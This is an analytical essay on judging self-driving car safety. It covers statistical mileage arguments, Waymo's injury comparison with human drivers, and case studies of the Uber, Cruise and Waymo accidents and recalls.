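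| Confidence before the road test | Starting odds | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | None |

Earlier evidence can therefore cut the test to a quarter of RAND's distance, but 69 million miles is still a lot to drive before release. The test gets shorter only because more of the proof comes from elsewhere. In the bottom row all of it does, so the developer needs no road test.

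Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety monitor, separate from the machine-learning software, could justify a high starting confidence because engineers can verify it by conventional means. That might work for a monitor that brakes for anything solid, but such a monitor would not help with the gap between two cones. A good record with similar products might also justify high starting confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 92 percent. But each success would have to be a car known to be 100 times safer than a human driver, and no car has been driven far enough to establish that.

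Faster computers have not removed the problem. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that developers can now run far more simulated tests, but must then ask whether those tests are trustworthy.

A high starting confidence also makes a death during the test much more damaging. One death raises the mileage required by the formula of Zhao and colleagues from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. A car as safe as the developer claimed would hardly ever kill anybody, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is less safe than claimed.

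If a developer changes the software after a car has completed its 69 million miles, Zhao and colleagues require further miles without a death. They require 19 million more if the developer is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, and 170 million more if the developer is 80 percent confident. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car to another city.

The records must also be detailed enough to distinguish between kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides when a car should intervene. A log might show four errors in 50,000 decisions without showing whether the monitor braked unnecessarily or missed a danger. They find that analysts who try to use such a log cautiously can still be dangerously optimistic. Classifying the errors is also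 hard, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't.

Bayesian methods may be more useful for deciding how large the next stage of deployment should be. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer predicts safety only over the next limited stretch of driving and expands as safe miles accumulate. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 730,000 miles a year. Even if they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would cause an expected 0.08 deaths in that year. A developer can therefore limit the harm of a first release by keeping the fleet small, without having measured the death rate.

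### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has now driven enough miles to compare its injury rates directly with those of human drivers. It counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that federal rules require. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. The comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways.

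Waymo makes three important adjustments to the human crash rates it compares itself with. First, it gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. This has a large effect, because the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark but 1.95 in Phoenix. Second, it raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Third, it counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because its own rate is calculated per driver. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles.

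| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals here account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crash count, which is about 183 in the first row and 3 in the second. They leave out errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong correction for unreported crashes. Even with no correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent, so that error could not reverse the result. But the possibility of such an error does undermine Waymo's September 2026 announcement that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, because without the correction the difference falls from 841 crashes to about 510.

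IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, also reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. That figure includes minor crashes, so it does not conflict with Waymo's 82 percent for injuries. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally.

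At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of RAND's 275 million. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistical claim about deaths and does not report them separately. The drop in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but only if deaths and serious injuries occur in roughly the same proportion as in human crashes. A rare software fault at high speed could change that proportion. The journalist David Zipper's Bloomberg feature *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) gives the answer "We Don't Know". That is still correct for deaths, although there is now good evidence about injuries on the streets where Waymo operates.

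### What the comparison may miss

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) lists several reasons to doubt conclusions from mileage, including that each software update may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate its total, and that researchers have long pooled different versions of a technology, such as automatic braking from several carmakers. The injury reduction has also been stable, at 80 percent after the first 7.1 million miles and 82 percent now. Updates have therefore not made the average worse, but one bad update might not show in the average. If one version doubled the injury rate for 10 million miles, it would add about 7 crashes to the 183, well within the range of chance. A separate count for that version would have about a two-in-three chance of revealing the increase. Waymo is right that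 dividing the miles weakens the statistics, but its fleet is now large enough for separate counts to be worth publishing.

Critics also point to the staff who help the cars remotely. Waymo says these staff supply information in unusual situations, and that an outside audit found the arrangement follows good industry practice. The crash rate measures the cars and the staff together. That is the right measure for pedestrians, since it makes no difference to them who worked out what to do. But the rate may no longer apply if the fleet grows faster than the staff, or if a power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help at once.

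Predicting the rate of harm in a new city is harder. The reduction in injury crashes already ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco, and none of the five cities gets much snow, unlike Denver, where Waymo announced driverless operation in July 2026. In New York, a report by Impact NYC found that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the city's taxis and other hired cars, but a higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this is wrong, and Waymo's own figures support him. Waymo reports one such crash per 90 million miles, so New York's hired drivers would have to be about nine times safer than ordinary drivers in Phoenix, who have the lowest human rate in Waymo's data. That is hard to believe unless Impact NYC counted differently. However, Waymo's rate is based on three crashes, so it could change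 noticeably within a few months.

Koopman also warns that companies have a reason to choose a flattering baseline, such as only the crashes for which their car was mostly to blame. Waymo's main comparison is not limited to those crashes, but its average human driver includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says it cannot separate out the sober drivers because nobody records how far they drive. The insurance study still found 90 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars when it compared them with vehicles from 2018 to 2021, so modern equipment explains little of the gap.

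The last objection is that the comparison may miss risk passed to other people. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out vehicles that were not touched. If a motorist swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the comparison does not include the crash. This is fair only if driverless cars cause such crashes about as often as human drivers do, and the rates might differ for crashes caused by unexpected stops. The data do include crashes in which a driver runs into a stopped Waymo. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and these have fallen by only 48 percent, compared with 96 percent for collisions at intersections.

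Waymo's cars show little sign of protecting motorists at the expense of people outside vehicles. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65 expected. But the figures don't count road crews separately, and this group is so small that its risk could double without visibly changing the total.

### Evidence that arrives after release

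Waymo could not have used these miles to justify its first release. When the company described its approval process in 2020, its cars had driven 74,000 miles without anybody at the wheel. Even with no injuries, that distance would have supported an upper limit of only one injury crash per 25,000 miles, while the human benchmark is about one per 265,000. Waymo had also driven some 20 million miles with test drivers, but they intervened when the cars got into difficulty, and the total was still a small fraction of RAND's 275 million. The decision therefore depended on hazard analysis, simulation, track tests and judgement. Waymo calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and uses its safety case to decide whether a car is safe enough.

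The good record since then is a reason to think the judgement was sound. It also justifies more initial confidence in Waymo's next release, provided the new cars and streets resemble the old ones. It does not justify the same confidence in a competitor with a different car and approval process.

A new version on familiar streets closely resembles the old one, but a move to freeways is a much bigger change. The crash comparison leaves freeways out because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. An injury count would also be slow to reveal the hazard in the closed lane, since a car can drive between the cones many times before it meets a worker. It is better to count how often cars enter closed lanes. To show that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in 10,000, a developer needs its cars to pass about 30,000 closures without entering any. A fleet of 2,000 cars that each drive 100 freeway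 miles a day would pass that many in 150 days, while 20 such cars would take 41 years. Supervised cars can supply some of the evidence before release, if engineers record the path the software had planned when the test driver took over.

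## What accidents and recalls show

Investigators can't estimate a rate of harm from one accident, but they can often work out why a car was deployed with a hazard. They can ask whether the developer had foreseen the hazard, what the car detected, and how often it made the same mistake before somebody intervened. Later events may show whether the repair worked. A company that releases a car early, expecting to find faults in service, must be able to correct them.

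The fullest public records concern Uber, Cruise and Waymo, and several of the Waymo records are recall reports. An American company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the regulator, NHTSA, and describe a remedy. For a driverless car, the remedy is usually a software update or a limit on where the car may go, so a recalled fleet can often keep running.

### Uber and the pedestrian outside a crosswalk

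On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour with an operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

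| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Nowhere, or straight on in the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then straight on in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
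| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 107 metres away and could have stopped in 38 metres, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also made no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only for someone it had classified as a pedestrian throughout, and it never classified her as one.

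When the software identified an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake hard when it didn't need to. After the delay, the design allowed full braking only if that would prevent the crash, not if it would only make the crash less severe. The car therefore sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact speed to under 20 miles an hour, assuming the brakes responded instantly. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because its radar could interfere with Uber's.

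All of this left the operator as the main protection. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

The people running the tests already knew about the hazard. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber had the information it needed from its road testing, but nobody had made handling jaywalkers a requirement for the software.

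Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This is fair evidence that Uber had fixed this fault, but engineers who know the details of a crash have an easier task than those who have to anticipate one. Uber returned to public roads that December on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles an hour and with two people in each car.

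### Cruise and the person under the car

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles an hour, according to Smart Cities Dive, then dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stopped where it was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car was already in the lane beside the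 kerb, but an error in its estimated position kept the software from recognising this. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her.

Pulling over is normally a safety measure, but here it caused further harm. In STPA's terms, "pull over" is an unsafe command when somebody is under the car. A design that relies on identifying the type of collision also needs a second check in case the identification is wrong. An analyst could have recorded both points before the crash, but it is not publicly known whether anyone at Cruise did.

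Cruise and General Motors also commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise told regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the findings with the state. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, but its representatives did not mention it. They meant to play a video and let it "speak for itself", but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. California's DMV, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

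The episode shows that gradual release depends on full accident reports as well as good engineering, because a regulator cannot decide whether a fleet should grow if the company leaves out the worst part of an accident. Quinn Emanuel's investigation also had gaps. The firm interviewed no regulators and did not assess the safety of the cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the investigation also did not cover General Motors' internal discussions, although General Motors was one of the firm's clients.

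### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, the company's announcement, cited millions of freeway miles with employees and guests, "comprehensive testing", operational preparation and work with safety officials, but gave no figures for roadworks. If the cars met one staffed closure every 1,000 miles, an invented rate, they would meet 3,000 in three million miles. Even if they handled every one, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 closures.

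The first reported failures came five months later. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee, which reviews events in service, met the next day. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

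On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause would be an example of individually sensible functions becoming dangerous in combination.

The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* describes cars driving past cones and flashing lights, and a rider who expected to die. There were no reports of injuries or deaths, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

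Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them the right priority, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had strayed. It started the update on 16 June, began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated every car by 29 June.

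The incidents resumed in the autumn. Waymo reported eight involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The sources give different dates for one event. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places what appears to be the same event, near Burlingame, in the following week, which fits the 9 November date in the recall.

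That week another Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Officials noted that the new incidents came after the spring's restrictions and corrections. KQED reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The order covers driverless tests as well as the public service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo cannot show that a fix works by running empty cars on those freeways. Like a developer before release, it needs evidence from simulation, test tracks or supervised driving.

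Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas. Potter counts this as the year's second halt to freeway rides in California in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 19 November Waymo filed a second recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries to NHTSA, but it had no final remedy, and Rivers found that it still had none on 30 November. Waymo also filed a recall on 19 November over traffic directed by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed a police officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision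 followed. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November.

### Why a quiet summer proved little

The incident counts in the two recalls don't show whether the repair worked. There were 13 entries in the six months before the June update and 11 incidents in the four and a half months after freeway trips resumed, which is a slightly higher monthly rate. But if Waymo's cars were driving twice as many freeway miles a month by the autumn, the rate per mile had fallen by more than two-fifths. Waymo has not published the mileage or the number of closures its cars passed without trouble, and it may not have counted incidents the same way in both recalls.

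The entries also came in clusters, falling on only three dates before the update, or roughly one date every two months. At that rate, a gap as long as the one between 25 June and 1 October would occur by chance about one time in five. Three months without a reported entry was therefore weak evidence that the repair had worked.

In April the cars missed signs on ramps, and in May they drove between cones. The cause of the autumn incidents is not yet public. All of these failures are examples of H1 from the earlier analysis, the hazard of a car driving in a closed lane, and a company can remove one cause of H1 while others remain. The June update included a more general safeguard, slowing down in any possible construction zone, but this helps only when the car detects that it may be in one.

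### School buses and flooded roads

In the school-bus case, an update created the fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a car with this software would stop or slow for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on while the lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this before the update, so testing the new prediction method alone could easily have missed the fault.

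Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports. Waymo decided on an urgent correction on 30 October, 38 days after the first event, and finished distributing it on 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 traffic citations for the fault but had hit nobody. Schools in Austin had recorded more than 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stay away at pick-up and drop-off times, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025).

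A year later, NHTSA is examining whether the update was good enough, in an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that it opened on 6 November 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. NHTSA is treating the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says that its cars behave much better near school buses and have had no citations since March. The later incidents show that the hazard persisted after the update, but they may have a different cause, and the opening of an inquiry does not establish that the update failed.

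Waymo acted faster on flooding. On 20 April 2026 an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That day Waymo restricted its cars at times and places where they were likely to encounter flooding on faster roads. Four days later it decided to issue a recall.

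This car's software needed a rule to stop when water might be too deep. Better water detection would not have stopped the car, but a design review could have found the missing rule. The restriction makes the car less likely to meet a flood but does not correct the software that let it drive on. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

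### The cases side by side

| Case | Was the kind of hazard known beforehand? | What did the car perceive? | Events before a restriction | Did the remedy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Yes, Uber trained operators for it | An object, but never a pedestrian | One death | In Uber's own simulation; later road tests were slow and few |
| Cruise, 2023 | Not public for a person under the car | The pedestrian before impact, then briefly her legs | One serious injury | Unclear; General Motors later stopped funding the service |
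| School buses, 2025 | Yes, the law requires drivers to stop | The bus, since the car first slowed or stopped | No restriction reported; 12 citations by the end of the update | In doubt; most incidents NHTSA identified came later |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Yes | The water | One | Restriction the same day; no final remedy in May |
| Freeway closures, spring 2026 | Yes | Not the ramp signs; unclear for the cones | Six, then seven more | No, incidents returned by October |
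| Freeway closures, autumn 2026 | Yes, from the spring | Not public | Eleven before California's order | No final remedy by 30 November |

In the cases where the details are public, the software mostly went wrong in interpreting a scene or choosing how to respond. Sensor range was not the main problem in any of them. Uber's car detected the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away, Cruise's car had tracked the person it hit, and Waymo's cars detected the buses and the flood. Design analysis and tests of whole situations were well suited to finding such errors, which better lidar would have done little to prevent.

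### Two readings of the freeway case

On the favourable reading, Waymo's monitoring worked. The company noticed the April and May entries, restricted freeway driving within a day of each cluster and told NHTSA what had happened. Its 24 reported freeway incidents led to no known injury, whereas Uber discovered its weakness through a death. Waymo also has far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do, which suggests that it usually catches serious faults in time.

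The harmless outcomes were partly luck. If each entry had a one-in-eight chance of ending in a collision, 24 in a row could still pass harmlessly about 4 percent of the time. The record therefore doesn't rule out a risk almost that high, and it is weaker evidence if several of the cars entered the same closure under the same conditions. Waymo also acted only after each cluster of entries, rather than after the first car. Stopping all freeway trips at the first entry on 18 May might have prevented some of the other six, depending on how far apart they were. After the Phoenix entries, the company had good reason to have such a rule ready.

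Waymo's response in the autumn is harder to defend. Eight incidents occurred over five weeks, and the published accounts mention no general restriction before the state intervened. Waymo may have made smaller changes that it has not described, but it did not keep its cars out of closed lanes.

A critic could say that Waymo found a foreseeable hazard by exposing the public to it, and that the hazard recurred after the company said it had corrected it. Road closures are common on freeways, and the robotaxi that got stuck in wet concrete had already shown that construction zones could cause trouble.

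Supporters of early release can answer that developers may know about a type of hazard without knowing what will trigger it. Freeway closures were a known hazard, but perhaps nobody had guessed that a car would drive between the cones to avoid some other danger. That is a reasonable defence of the May entries, which involved a conflict between two goals in the software. It is much weaker for the April entries, when cars drove past signs into roadworks that the authorities had planned. A developer can put up a ramp-closure sign on a test track in an afternoon. Waymo may have done so and found that the car responded correctly, since a few successful runs would not reveal an occasional failure, but it has not published the results.

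The fault's return is a more serious problem for gradual release than its first appearance. By October Waymo had seen 13 entries, identified likely causes and updated every car. It still had to prove that the update worked across the closures its cars would meet. The later incidents show that whatever proof it relied on in June was not enough. More analysis before the 2025 launch might have prevented the first entries, but a company also needs such analysis each time it ends a restriction.

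### What the public record leaves out

Recalls are a poor guide to how many hazards developers catch before release. If engineers find during track testing that a car ignores a closure sign, they correct the software and nobody files a report. The public sees only the failures that developers did not catch. Six cases like these can therefore show that analysis missed particular hazards, but not that it rarely works.

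Waymo appears so often partly because it runs a large driverless fleet and has to file these reports. The absence of a recall at another company is weak evidence that its system is safer. A competitor with 50 cars might enter closed lanes far more often per mile and still have too few incidents to attract attention. A company that keeps a driver at the wheel may have no incidents because the driver steers around the cones.

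Uber's case is the best documented because a federal agency with no stake in the company investigated it and published second-by-second data. The Cruise findings came from firms that Cruise paid, and Waymo wrote the recall chronologies itself. After the Uber crash, NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and evaluate those assessments itself. In 2019, submitting an assessment and following NHTSA's guidance were both voluntary.

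There is even less evidence about robots in homes, shops and care homes, since hardly any manufacturers publish comparable accounts of their failures. A robot waiter that nearly spills hot coffee on a child reveals a hazard without injuring anyone, as a car does when it drives through an empty closed lane. Unless the owner reports the incident, the next developer will have to rediscover the hazard.
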